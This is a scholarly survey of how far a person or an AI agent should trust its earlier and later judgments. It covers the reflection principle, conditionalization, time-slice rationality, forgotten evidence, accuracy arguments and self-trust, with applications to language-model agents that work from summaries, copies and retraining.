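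### Qualified Reflection and Distorted Reflection

Other philosophers had proposed an escape clause. Ned Hall limited the principle to people who expect to receive true evidence and respond to it rationally, and Adam Elga to people who trust both their future memory and their future judgment. Briggs makes the clause exact. Let B1, B2, ..., Bn be the complete bodies of evidence that a person might receive between now and the later time, exactly one of which is true. Qualified Reflection, in the notation used earlier for present and later credences, is

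P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r, provided that for every B in the list,

(i) P0(P0(A | B) = P1(A | B)) = 1, and

(ii) P0(B | P1(B) = 1) = 1

Condition (i) means she is certain that she will not change her mind about how strongly each body of evidence supports A. Condition (ii) means she is certain that any evidence she comes to accept will be true. Briggs also assumes that she knows her own present credences and is certain that conditionalization is the right way to update. Qualified Reflection then follows from the laws of probability, without an argument about bets.

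The diner, the traveler and Persi's friend all fail condition (i), because each thinks she might respond to her evidence in a way that she now rejects. The drug case can fail either condition. If LSQ makes a person more confident than her evidence warrants, she fails (i), and if it gives her false beliefs that would justify the confidence, she fails (ii). When she is certain that she will take the drug, there is another sign that her change of opinion isn't learning. Huttegger proved that a change of opinion can be modeled as conditionalization only if the present credence is a suitable average of the possible later ones, and a tiny credence in being able to fly cannot be an average of credences that are all 0.99.

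The scientist meets both conditions, so Briggs concludes that she should follow the principle after all. This is less harsh than it sounds, because she already knows that small-town discoveries have a poor record, and that is evidence about her own discovery. She may have practical reasons to be more confident, for example if confidence helps a scientific career, but those are not evidence that her hypothesis is true. If she instead expects the coming evidence to be misleading, her situation is like that of Persi's friend.

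Whether the student should defer to the person she would become at William James University depends on what she thinks of the place. She has no reason to defer if she regards it as a threat to her standards. If she thinks that she is bad at noticing evidence about God and that the professors would teach her to notice it, she should defer. She may also expect some of both, perhaps learning to recognize a new kind of evidence but then slightly overvaluing it.

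Qualified Reflection is of little use to someone who has even a slight doubt about her future reasoning, because its conditions demand certainty. For such people, Briggs offers Distorted Reflection:

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r − Dr

Dr = Σ [r − P0(A | W)] × P0(W) / P0(P1(A) = r)

Each W is a possible case in which she receives a particular body of evidence and her later credence is r, and the sum covers all such cases. Dr is therefore how much too high she expects a later credence of r to be. It is negative if she expects that credence to be too low.

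In the case of Persi, A is the claim that the coin landed heads, and r is 1. Her later credence in heads will be 1 only if Persi reports heads, which has a probability of 0.5. Given that report, the probability of heads is 0.95. So

D = (1 − 0.95) × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.05

and her present credence in heads, supposing that she will become certain of it, should be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The answer stays the same if Persi talks faster when he is guessing and she could in principle notice this but won't. The probability that he quickly reports heads is 0.05, and then heads is only 50 percent likely. The probability that he slowly reports heads is 0.45, and then heads is certain. This gives D = (0.5 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.45) / 0.5, which is again 0.05. A large error that she thinks unlikely has the same effect as a small one that she is sure of.

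The formula also shows how trust in a later judgment should vary with how strongly a person suspects she has been drugged. Briggs imagines that God might come down from the clouds and tell a person that she can fly. Hearing this would justify a credence of 0.99 that she can fly, while on any other evidence her credence should be 0.001. The drug LSQ makes her believe she has heard the announcement. Suppose that the chance of a real announcement is 0.001 and doesn't depend on whether she takes the drug.

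| Chance that she takes LSQ | Credence that she can fly, supposing her later credence is 0.99 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.002 |

If she is certain to take the drug, her later confidence does not change her credence. If she is as unlikely to take LSQ as to receive a divine announcement, she should think there is about an even chance that she can fly. The man at dinner could also use the formula. If he thinks he has a 60 percent chance of driving home safely when he is 95 percent sure of it after brandy, then D is 0.35.

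Distorted Reflection is true of anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability. The terms containing r add up to r, and the rest add up to P0(A | P1(A) = r), so the formula reduces to the statement that this conditional credence equals itself. Briggs acknowledges this and compares the formula to Bayes' theorem, which also follows from the laws of probability and is useful because it breaks a hard calculation into easier parts. But because the formula holds for any such credences, a person cannot learn from it how much to distrust herself. She has to estimate that from her record or from what she knows about the drug, the magician or the brandy.

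### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs still has to show that people who don't conditionalize are incoherent, whereas people who violate reflection are only self-doubting. Briggs separates the two with a method now known as the suppositional test. One holds fixed the bets a person actually accepts and asks whether they would also lose if the facts, including facts about her own beliefs, were different. She is incoherent if the bets lose in every situation she can suppose, but she may just be doubting herself if they lose only in situations where her beliefs would lead her to accept them.

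In the rain example from the betting argument, if the agent's later credence is not 0.5, the bookmaker offers her no third bet and she loses $2 on the first two. If her later credence had been 0.5 and the day had been dry, those two bets alone would have won her $18. Since they do not lose money in every situation, she counts as self-doubting.

In the argument for conditionalization, the third bet depends on what evidence the person receives, not on her credence. Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that the person cannot be mistaken about her evidence, and so considers only situations in which that evidence is true. A person who fails to conditionalize loses money overall in every such situation, so she counts as incoherent.

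Mahtani's objection begins by supposing that the self-doubting agent will know, at the later time, whether her credence is 0.5. This knowledge is then part of her evidence, so by Briggs's own rule it has to be true in every situation that the test considers. That rules out the dry day on which she wins $18. She loses money in all the remaining situations, so she counts as incoherent. But she has the same doubts as before, and the only difference is that she will know her own mind better. In the repaired version of Talbott's case, the diner would become incoherent merely because somebody was going to offer her a bet on that evening's meal and her answer would reveal what she believed.

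Briggs accepted this result in correspondence with Mahtani. On this stricter view, a coherent person has to know for certain that she will conditionalize, not just do so by luck. Mahtani thinks this requirement is too strong. Suppose someone watching a chess game hears from a very reliable master that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She knows the rules well enough to work out which player it is. She runs through the moves quickly and gets the right answer, but she is only fairly confident that she made no mistake. It would be strange to call her incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the test fails, and that the betting arguments for reflection and for conditionalization probably have to be rejected together.

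### The exchange of 2023

In a 2023 Noûs article, published with a reply from van Fraassen, Rescorla agrees that the suppositional test fails but separates the two betting arguments differently. Lewis had assumed that the agent and the bookmaker both learn something true. Rescorla drops this assumption and lets both become certain of the same falsehood, for example because they have misread an instrument. Even then, an agent who fails to conditionalize faces a sure loss, but one who merely violates reflection does not.

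The rain agent shows why. Suppose she later becomes certain that her credence in rain is 0.5, and conditionalizes on that. Her credence in rain is then actually 0.25, because that was her earlier credence in rain on the supposition that her later credence would be 0.5. The bookmaker, who also believes her credence is 0.5, offers her a ticket for $20 that pays $40 if it rains. She values the ticket at only $10, so she turns it down. Without this third bet, the first two no longer guarantee a loss.

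This also gives Rescorla an answer to Mahtani's puzzle about self-knowledge. Suppose someone is only 20 percent confident that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Both are names for Venus, so if she bets that they are different, she is bound to lose. But she doesn't know that, so the bet doesn't show that she is irrational. Rescorla infers that a loss counts as sure only if the agent herself can see no possible way to avoid it. The diner may in fact know her later credence when the time comes, but she cannot now rule out misreading it, and if she did, she might come out ahead.

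Rescorla grants that a betting argument supports one very weak version of the reflection principle, which applies only to people who know their own credences perfectly and see no possibility of losing that knowledge. Since no such people exist, he dismisses reflection and its weaker variants as "red herrings" that distract from better questions about how to assign credences.

*Reflection and conditionalization* (van Fraassen, 2023) replies to Rescorla and defends principles he rejects, drawing on a debate from the 1970s and results from the 1980s. Van Fraassen approaches opinion formation in light of practical requirements, including coherence at a given time and a policy for updating. He grants that Rescorla's results have value where formal epistemology borders on theories of cognition.

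Van Fraassen and Rescorla mean different things by a credence. Van Fraassen treats it as something a person expresses, while Rescorla treats it as a fact about her mind that she can get wrong. Rescorla's view seems better for deciding whether to rely on a later judgment, because that depends on how the judgment will come about. But the disagreement makes little difference to the cases themselves, since van Fraassen does not think that someone about to take LSQ, a drug that would convince her she can fly, should prepare to fly.

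### How far to trust a later judgment

The reflection principle survives in a weaker form, in which one should trust a later judgment to the extent that one expects it to rest on true evidence, properly used. That evidence has to include what one knows now. If the later self will have forgotten it, the later self should instead trust the earlier judgment. Spohn has proposed a backward-looking counterpart of the principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

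An agent also shouldn't give up information just to satisfy the original principle. The agent Zollman and Dorst describe, who will find out if the coin lands heads but not if it lands tails, could satisfy the principle by resolving to ignore the coin. But suppose she will later be offered a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails. If she ignores the coin she will always decline, whereas if she lets herself learn about heads she will accept exactly when she is going to win, which is worth 50 cents on average. Zollman and Dorst show that, whatever decision she faces, she expects to do at least as well by learning about heads as by ignoring the coin. So she can sensibly leave a decision to her later self without adopting that self's credences now.

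AI systems can fail in several of the same ways. An agent whose conversation is about to be compacted is like Talbott's diner, because any later doubts may come only from the missing evidence. If developers can edit its transcript, the agent may also be like the traveler to Shangri-La, unable to rely on a record that happens to be accurate. An agent about to read persuasive falsehoods on the web should expect to become too confident, as Persi's friend does. Retraining resembles enrollment at William James University, because the new version may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The old version has reason to defer to the new one only if the training is likely to improve its standards.

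## Does an earlier judgment have authority over a later one?

An agent that rereads its own notes has to decide how much weight to give its earlier opinions. The standard theory already gives them a role, because an agent that conditionalizes computes its new credence from its old ones. Two doctors with all the same evidence may therefore respond differently to the same positive blood test if they disagreed beforehand about how likely an infection would be given a positive result.

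A doctor's old opinion may matter only because it stores what she learned in training. If so, anyone else's equally well-informed opinion would serve her just as well. Or it may have some authority over her because it was hers, though several philosophers have argued that it does not.

### The belief-downloader

Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, accepts that people need their past beliefs. They rarely store their evidence separately from the conclusions they drew from it, so discarding the conclusions would mean losing most of what they had learned. But this might show only that information is worth keeping, not that agreeing with one's earlier self has any value. Ordinary cases don't show whether it does. If a person thinks she formed a belief carefully, that is already a reason to keep it, and if she thinks she formed it badly, even someone who values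 such agreement would give it up.

Christensen imagines an amateur with a serious interest in fish who meets a professional ichthyologist at a party. The amateur has a device that can scan both their brains, find a claim about fish on which they disagree, and replace his belief with the professional's. He doesn't know which belief would change, so he has no reason to doubt any particular one. It still seems sensible to use the device, because the professional is more likely to be right. If the other guest knew less about fish than the amateur, using it would be foolish. If the guest were exactly as reliable, Christensen thinks it would make no difference whether the amateur used it. But if agreeing with one's past self had any value of its own, that value would break the tie, and the amateur should leave the device off.

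He concludes that people deciding what to believe next should not give an opinion special weight just because it is their own. He calls this Epistemic Impartiality. It concerns only the pursuit of truth, so someone escaping a burning building may still have an excellent practical reason not to reconsider the route.

Christensen admits that the example has a flaw. Suppose the device changes the amateur's belief about the number of trout species from 17 to 18. If he remembers believing 17 until a moment ago, that memory is evidence against his new belief, and if the device erases the memory too, he loses knowledge about himself. So the intuition about the tie is less clear than it seems. The rest of the example is unaffected, because it depends on who is more likely to be right.

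Something like the device exists for language models, since a developer can replace a model's earlier reply with another model's. If Christensen is right, a model with both its own earlier answer and another model's answer in its context should weigh them by how reliable each source is, without favoring its own.

### The time-slice view

A time-slice is a person as she is at a single moment. Hedden argued in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) that what a person should believe at one moment does not directly depend on what she believes at any other. Her past can matter only through the traces it has left in her present mind. Hedden also accepts a version of impartiality, on which a person should treat her beliefs about her own past and future opinions just as she treats her beliefs about other people's. Sarah Moss named the view "time-slice epistemology" and proposed reading even conditionalization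 as a rule about the credences a person has at one time.

Hedden's main argument against conditionalization uses a puzzle about personal identity. A woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. It scans and vaporizes her body, then builds one exact duplicate in Los Angeles, called Lefty, and another in San Francisco, called Righty. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. But we can work out what Lefty should believe about quantum mechanics without settling this, because her present evidence is enough. Conditionalization ties Lefty's credences to Pre's only if they are the same person. If they aren't, Lefty has only just come into existence and may start from any reasonable credences. Hedden rejects the rule because it makes what Lefty should believe about physics depend on the metaphysics of identity.

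Hedden also argues that being rational means making sense given one's perspective on the world. That perspective consists of one's present mental states, which don't include beliefs one has completely forgotten.

In place of conditionalization, Hedden proposes that there is a single reasonable set of starting credences, P, and that a person whose total evidence is now E should have credence P(H|E) in any claim H. This rule gives the same results as conditionalization as long as she only gains evidence. If her evidence grows from E1 to E1 & E2, her credence in H goes from P(H|E1) to P(H|E1 & E2), which is also the result of conditionalizing her earlier credences on E2. The two rules differ when she loses evidence. Conditionalization lets her credences change only when she learns something, so she should stay certain of what she had for breakfast years after forgetting the meal, while Hedden's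 rule lets her confidence fade.

Hedden's puzzle arises routinely for software because operators can copy or reset a conversation, or continue it with a different model. If Hedden is right, nobody has to decide whether the result is the same system as before, because what it should conclude depends on its present context and whatever training has built into it. Parallel copies raise a related problem, since a single agent that believes both a claim and its denial is irrational, while two agents who disagree need not be. For cases where it is unclear whether there is one agent or several, *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* concludes that there are far more agents than people usually suppose, and that which of them to assess depends on the purpose of the assessment. A user who gets contradictory answers from two copies of a model might reasonably treat the company's service as one agent,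 even if an engineer treats each copy as a separate agent.

### Rules for processes

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that a flying arrow never moves because at any instant it occupies just one place. The mistake is to assume that whatever happens over a stretch of time must also happen at some instant within it. Likewise, even if what a person should believe at each instant depends only on that instant, there may be further rules about how she gets from one belief to the next. A police officer's order not to move is also a rule about change over time, since nobody can break it at a single instant.

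Podgorski holds that these rules apply to processes such as reasoning, in which one mental state causes another. This view also covers the teletransporter case, because Lefty's thinking continues a process that began in Pre, whether or not they are the same person.

Podgorski supports the view with a story about a friend, Minnie, who lies about her plans for fun. Her promise to come to a party is normally good evidence that she will stay away. But she is superstitious and always keeps promises made on the thirteenth of the month, which is today. Her host takes all this into account in forming a belief about whether she will come, but he forgets the date at the very moment he finishes. His remaining evidence suggests that she will stay away, so the time-slice view implies that he should believe she will. Podgorski thinks the host should believe that she will come, because he was responding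 to good evidence and has had no chance to respond to its loss. Language models are often in the host's position, since some applications delete a model's reasoning once it has produced an answer. It would be strange to call the answer unreasonable because the remaining text no longer supports it.

In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but grants that processes like reasoning may be subject to requirements, provided that these derive from more basic requirements that apply at single moments. The remaining dispute, about which kind of requirement is more basic, makes little difference to what anyone should do.

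Other objections are harder to answer. *Don't Stop Believing* (Carr 2015) describes a man with strong views on whether capital punishment deters crime. He reads a study that counts against his view, involuntarily discards it, and remains as confident as before. At every later moment his beliefs fit the evidence he still has, so they are rational on the time-slice view, yet this is a standard example of irrationality. Hedden has a partial answer. If the man tends to discard unwelcome evidence, that tendency is a flaw he has now, and one can criticize it without mentioning his past. But if he lost the tendency after discarding the study, Hedden would accept that he is no longer irrational.

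Carr also imagines someone whose entire set of beliefs changes at random every minute. When asked where she is from, she says Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. Her beliefs are coherent at each moment, but she is clearly doing worse than someone with stable beliefs. A time-slice theorist might answer that her evidence changes every minute too. Podgorski and Carr both reply that this depends on what evidence is. If her evidence is what she knows, it changes only because her beliefs do. If it is what she is experiencing right now, it is too limited to support most of what anyone believes. This second problem is less serious for language models, because a model's whole context is available to it at once. It arises mostly when something removes part of that context.

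### Copying and keeping

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) thinks that the time-slice view misunderstands rules like conditionalization. These rules describe how a person's state should change as information comes in, rather than telling her to look up her old credences and adopt a revised version of them. Her state can change in the right way even if she has no access to the earlier one. Carr credits Schwarz with an analogy to someone building a robot to gather information in an unknown environment, who would program it to retain what it learned. People who design AI agents are in much the same position as this builder.

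Schwarz tests the two approaches with a case about copying. A coin has a 99 percent chance of landing heads, and there are 100 identical rooms. An experimenter puts a woman and her friend Pedro to sleep and tosses the coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter puts the woman in one room, and a machine splits Pedro into 99 duplicates, one for each of the other rooms. If it lands tails, there is one Pedro and 99 duplicates of the woman. Everyone wakes up knowing the setup. The woman can tell she isn't Pedro or one of his duplicates, and has to decide how confident to be that the coin landed heads.

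Before falling asleep, she had a credence of 0.99 in heads. Schwarz argues that she should keep it, because she has learned nothing since that she would earlier have considered relevant. But suppose she goes only by her present evidence, and considers herself equally likely to be in any of the rooms. Then the probabilities are

heads, and she is not a Pedro: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

tails, and she is not a Pedro: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

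The two are equal, so her credence in heads should be 0.5. If the experimenter ran this 100 times and got 99 heads, the woman would wake 99 times after heads and 99 times after the single tails. The answer 0.99 matches the share of experiments that come up heads, and 0.5 matches the share of her wakings that follow heads.

Another reason Schwarz prefers the conservative answer is that someone who goes only by present evidence could manipulate her own beliefs. If she found a lump in her neck and feared cancer, she could have 100 duplicates of herself made, each with a harmless cyst. She would then have to conclude that she was probably one of the duplicates, with a harmless lump. Schwarz admits that most of these cases are far-fetched. They are less far-fetched for software that an operator can easily copy, and an agent that could talk itself out of believing bad news by copying itself would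 be unreliable.

### When the grounds are gone

Suppose a coding agent resumes work from a summary of an earlier session. One line reads, "Version 4 of this library corrupts large files, so stay on version 3." The summary doesn't include the evidence for this conclusion. Philosophers call this a case of forgotten evidence.

Gilbert Harman defended keeping such conclusions in his 1986 book *Change in View*. People cannot remember why they came to hold many of their most reasonable beliefs, so a rule that required them to remember would make most of what they know unjustified. Christensen, for example, believed that India had more people than the United States but couldn't recall where he had learned it. Harman proposed that a person may go on accepting something unless there is a special reason not to, which is a form of epistemic conservatism, the view that already holding a belief gives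 some reason to keep it. On this view, the coding agent would stay on version 3 without asking for proof.

Tyler Burge gave a different account in the 1990s, based on the role of memory in reasoning. A mathematician on the last page of a long proof relies on a result from the third page without adding the premise that she seems to remember proving it. If she had to add that premise, no long proof would be purely mathematical. In Burge's view, memory preserves a conclusion together with whatever justification it originally had. On this view, an agent that reached a conclusion through careful tests in an earlier session is still justified in believing it, but if the agent was guessing, writing the conclusion down did not make it better supported.

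Strict conditionalization is more demanding than either. Since the agent has learned nothing new about the library, it should be exactly as confident as it was when it had the test results. But as Carr notes, the rule also requires an agent to keep its evidence, and this agent has lost it. She suggests that the norms of rationality may be ranked, as traffic laws are. A driver shouldn't get a speeding ticket, but if she does, she should pay it, and if she doesn't pay, she should go to her court hearing. Likewise, someone who can't be coherent both over time and at each moment should at least be coherent now. So once the evidence is gone, even a defender of rules that apply over time may give much the same advice as Hedden.

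A time-slice theorist treats the line in the summary as present evidence. Christensen thought he should keep his belief about India, but only because he had reason to think it reliable. People didn't usually correct his geography, he had gone to school and read newspapers, and his family had connections to India. The coding agent can ask similar questions about its summary, such as whether earlier sessions usually tested a claim before recording it.

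On all four approaches, then, the agent should rely on the line in ordinary cases. The approaches differ when the conclusion had a bad origin that the agent can't detect. If the conclusion was a guess, Burge would call the agent's belief unjustified, while Harman would let the agent keep it. Hedden would call it reasonable as long as the present evidence supports it. He says the same even of someone who once forgot all the evidence against a belief because of prejudice, as long as that person has since lost the prejudice and has no reason to suspect what happened. The agent can't act on this difference, but a developer investigating the failure can, because on Hedden's view the fault lies entirely in the earlier session.

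For notes and summaries, treating the line as evidence seems best. Burge's account assumes that a memory comes from the person's own past thinking, but a developer or another model may have written the text in an agent's context. His account fits a chain of reasoning in progress much better. If a model stopped to estimate the reliability of each earlier line, every estimate would require further reasoning, whose reliability the model would also have to estimate.

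### The accuracy argument and its gap

In *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006), Greaves and Wallace defended conditionalization without using bets. They asked which updating rule an agent should expect to give the best results, judged only by how the agent's credences relate to the truth. They proved that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes this expected value.

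*What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) illustrates the argument with a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. Her credences are 0.60 for Panama City and 0.20 for Pensacola, both in Florida, and 0.15 for Mobile and 0.05 for Biloxi, both outside it. She is about to ask a friend whether the hurricane hit Florida. Either answer will leave two towns, one three times as likely as the other, so conditionalization would give her credences of 0.75 and 0.25.

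One common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between her credence in each town and the truth, counted as 1 for the town that was hit and 0 for the others. If she plans to end up at 0.75 and 0.25, her penalty will be 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if the more likely town was hit and 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125 if the other was. Her credences before the call give the more likely town a 0.75 chance of being the one hit, so her expected penalty is 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375, which is lower than under other plans.

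| Plan for responding to the answer | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore it and keep the old credences | 0.575 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.380 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 (conditionalization) | 0.375 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.380 |
| Become certain of the likelier town | 0.500 |

This shows which plan she should make before the call. But suppose the friend says that the hurricane hit Florida, and she finds herself at 0.70 for Panama City and 0.30 for Pensacola. Calculated with these new credences, the expected penalty is 0.420 for keeping them and 0.425 for switching to the ones she had planned, so she now expects to be more accurate if she doesn't switch. The argument can't rule this out, because it relies on a scoring method by which any coherent set of credences has the lowest expected penalty when the calculation uses those same credences.

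Pettigrew distinguishes between planning to conditionalize, being disposed to do so and actually doing it. The standard arguments directly support only the plan or the disposition. Moving from the plan to the conduct requires a further principle that people should carry out their earlier plans when nothing relevant has changed. That principle gives authority to an earlier state of mind, and time-slice theorists deny that earlier states have such authority.

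*Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) returns to an argument by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew that does not rely on plans. The argument uses the old credences to score each possible new set, counting only the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. In the hurricane case, the planned credences score 0.60 × 0.125 + 0.20 × 1.125 = 0.300, while 0.70 and 0.30 score 0.304. Lower scores are better, so conditionalization is again the better choice, this time after the friend has answered. But a meteorologist who has already abandoned her old credences can ask why she should still calculate with them.

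Schwarz and Podgorski would deny that she faces a choice. If conditionalization describes how a well-functioning mind changes, the change either happens properly or goes wrong, and she needs no further reason to permit it. This answer works for a program that updates its probabilities by a fixed formula, but a language model may not follow a plan it wrote down at an earlier turn.

Accuracy can also be a reason to give up what one knows. Carr shows this with a version of Christensen's device. A coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of landing heads. One person learns how it landed, and her colleague learns whether it is fair. The device would let her trade her information for her colleague's, without knowing beforehand what her colleague learned. If she has learned that the coin landed heads, her expected penalty is 0.48 if she keeps her credences and 0.275 if she trades,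 so she expects the trade to make her more accurate. If it landed tails, the figures are about 0.44 and 0.71, and she should refuse. The example suggests that an agent should give up an earlier judgment when it can replace it with a better-informed one, even if it loses some information. This doesn't contradict Greaves and Wallace, who compare only plans that assign particular credences to each piece of evidence.

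### Switching between 0.6 and 0.7

Some philosophers think that the same evidence can make more than one credence reasonable. Suppose an agent managing a company's purchases has to estimate the probability that a supplier will deliver on time, and its evidence makes both 0.6 and 0.7 reasonable. It settles on 0.6 in the morning, then moves to 0.7 in the afternoon, having learned nothing new.

Conditionalization forbids this. The agent was free to start at either figure, but it has to stay there unless it gets new evidence. Defenders of the time-slice view have more difficulty explaining what is wrong, since both credences are reasonable when the agent has them. Hedden gives the extreme example of Fickle Frank, a physicist who favors one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, with no new evidence. Nobody would object if different physicists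 at a conference held these views.

Hedden prefers to deny that such permissive cases exist, on the grounds that any body of evidence supports exactly one response. Someone who thought 0.7 equally reasonable would have to regard her own 0.6 as an accident of her history. If considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power favor different figures, and no way of weighing them is best, Hedden thinks she should adopt the whole range from 0.6 to 0.7 instead of a point within it. For those who believe in permissive cases, Hedden offers a fallback principle that a person should not, at any given time, plan or be disposed to abandon her present credences for others. This principle makes a habit of switching irrational, but Hedden acknowledges that it may still allow a large change when a disposition fails to operate.

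The accuracy calculation gives a similar result. At 0.6, the agent expects a penalty for that one credence of 0.24 if it stays and 0.25 if it moves to 0.7. At 0.7, it expects 0.21 if it stays and 0.22 if it goes back. The agent therefore has no accuracy-based reason to switch deliberately from 0.6 to 0.7, but it also has none to return if it has drifted to 0.7.

Switching can also cost money. When the agent's probability for an on-time delivery is 0.7, it would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the delivery is on time. At 0.6 it would sell the ticket for 60 cents, so it loses 10 cents each time it buys and then sells. Like Christensen, Hedden thinks such a loss is no more a sign of irrationality in one person over time than it would be in two people. He compares it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off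 than if they had cooperated.

Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree with Christensen that there is no general pressure on people to agree with their earlier selves, but argue that there is such pressure in particular cases. A long project is a plausible example, since planning needs some coherence over time. Suppose the purchasing agent orders from a backup supplier whenever its credence in an on-time delivery is below 0.65, and cancels the backup whenever it is above. If its credence moves back and forth between 0.6 and 0.7, the agent will keep ordering and canceling, and pay a fee each time, although neither credence is a mistake.

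The agent therefore has a good reason to stay at 0.6 until it learns something new. But it would have the same reason if it had taken over the project from another model that had settled on 0.6, so the reason doesn't depend on whose judgment it was. This reason matters more for language models than for most people, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A model that estimates the chance afresh every turn may move from 0.6 to 0.7 without having reconsidered anything.

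## How much weight should an earlier judgment get as evidence?

An agent that treats its old notes as evidence has to decide how strong that evidence is. It can estimate how often its earlier judgments on similar questions were right, as it would for a colleague's. But it has to use its own reasoning to make that estimate, so it must already trust itself to some extent.

### Why some self-trust is unavoidable

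Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), asks how far people should trust their opinions and the faculties that produce them. He argues that nobody can show their faculties are reliable without begging the question, because any argument for this has to use those faculties. Descartes tried to get around this by proving that a good God would not let people be wrong about what they find impossible to doubt. But he had to trust the steps of that proof because he found them impossible to doubt.

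People can check one faculty against another, for example by looking at a room to see whether they remember it correctly. But *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* (Zagzebski, 2013) argues that they have no position outside all their faculties from which to check them together. Zagzebski thinks the internal checks are still worth making, since many beliefs fail them and "a circular test is better than no test". She defines self-trust as having the confidence in one's faculties that one would have if there were non-circular support for them. This involves assuming that they are reliable and also relying on them. A person can think a colleague reliable without ever consulting him, but she has to rely on her own faculties because she has nothing to use in place of them as a whole.

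Lehrer (1997) holds that reason and knowledge depend on self-trust. His central principle is "I am trustworthy in what I accept", where accepting a claim means endorsing it on reflection, with the aim of accepting only truths. He infers that a person who accepts something in this way is trustworthy, and therefore reasonable, in accepting it. Engel (2012), in *Trust and the doxastic family*, asks how trustworthiness is supposed to follow from acceptance. This worry is serious, because someone whose reflection regularly misled her could use the same argument.

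Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, finds a more modest defense in Foley's work. People cannot form beliefs without using their faculties, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so using them is at least permissible. The faculties people can't do without include the ability to follow an inference and the short-term memory that holds the steps of a proof. A language model in the middle of a proof depends on its earlier lines in much the same way. But it could manage without last week's notes, so this defense doesn't cover relying on them.

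Foley and Zagzebski both argue that people who trust themselves must, to be consistent, give some initial trust to others, since other people have the same faculties. Fricker disagrees. She thinks people learn from experience whom to trust about what, without needing to compare others with themselves. If Foley and Zagzebski are right, a model has an especially strong reason to trust notes by an identical copy of itself. But the copy is also likely to make the same mistakes, which limits the value of its agreement as evidence. Fricker's approach seems more useful for an agent, because it focuses on how often such notes have been right.

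### Experts, gurus and advisers

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats a person's past and future selves as advisers. In his terms, the reflection principle tells people to treat their future selves as experts, whose credences they should simply adopt. Elga adds a rule for an adviser who reasons well but lacks some information. Suppose a woman has secretly been seeding the clouds, and a forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5 percent. She should not adopt that figure. She should adopt the credence the forecaster would have in rain, given that someone had been seeding the clouds. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats this way a guru. In symbols,

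P(H | adviser has credences P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is the information that she has and the adviser lacks. An agent can treat its earlier self as a guru too. If its notes blame the cache for a fault, and a user has since reported that the fault persists with the cache switched off, the agent should ask how confident the earlier session would have been given that report. This amounts to conditionalizing the earlier session's credences on the new information.

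Complete deference is rarely sensible, even to a guru. If a forecaster is confident that it will rain eggplants, her listeners should conclude that something is wrong with her. For partial deference, Elga proposes a rule for when a person and her adviser disagree. Her confidence in her own answer should equal the chance she would have given herself, before considering the question, of being right if they disagreed. If she has already considered the question, she should set that reasoning aside when she estimates this chance.

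Elga supports this with two friends who judge horse races equally well. If one of them could reasonably be 70 percent confident that she was right whenever they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements she would expect to have been right in about 70. She would conclude that she was the better judge without having learned the result of a single race. Elga thinks this is absurd, and concludes that the friends should give their opinions equal weight. Thomas Kelly had argued instead that whoever judged the evidence correctly may keep their opinion, but the friends cannot tell who that is by comparing their verdicts. An agent that always favored its latest answer over its notes would likewise keep counting each disagreement between them as evidence that it had improved.

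The circumstances of a disagreement can justify favoring one side. Suppose two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates $28 each while the other calculates $280 each. The first may be confident that she is right, because even before doing the calculation, she would have expected to be right in any disagreement where the other answer struck her as absurd. If her friend finds $28 equally absurd, she may no longer have this reason to favor her own answer.

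Elga also applies the rule to someone who now rejects a philosophical theory that she accepted years ago. She should set aside both her new reasoning and her old conclusion, and ask which self she would expect to be right. She may have become sharper since then, or learned something relevant. The answer also depends on how far she still agrees with her earlier self on related questions. After a religious conversion or a scientific revolution, she may share so few of her earlier views that the old opinion deserves hardly any weight. Similarly, an agent that finds several mistakes elsewhere in its notes about a program should put less weight on its earlier conclusion about the cache.

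### Evidence about one's own reliability

Philosophers call evidence about one's own reliability higher-order evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot named Aisha draws a conclusion about her flight from her dials, gauges and maps, and this evidence does support it. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, which impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only 50 percent of the time.

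Aisha's altitude gives her reason to doubt how she reached her conclusion, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim itself. This makes it different from ordinary new evidence, such as an updated weather forecast. As Christensen (2010) points out in *Higher-Order Evidence*, a new forecast may show that yesterday's credence in sunshine no longer fits the evidence, but it doesn't suggest that anyone reasoned badly yesterday.

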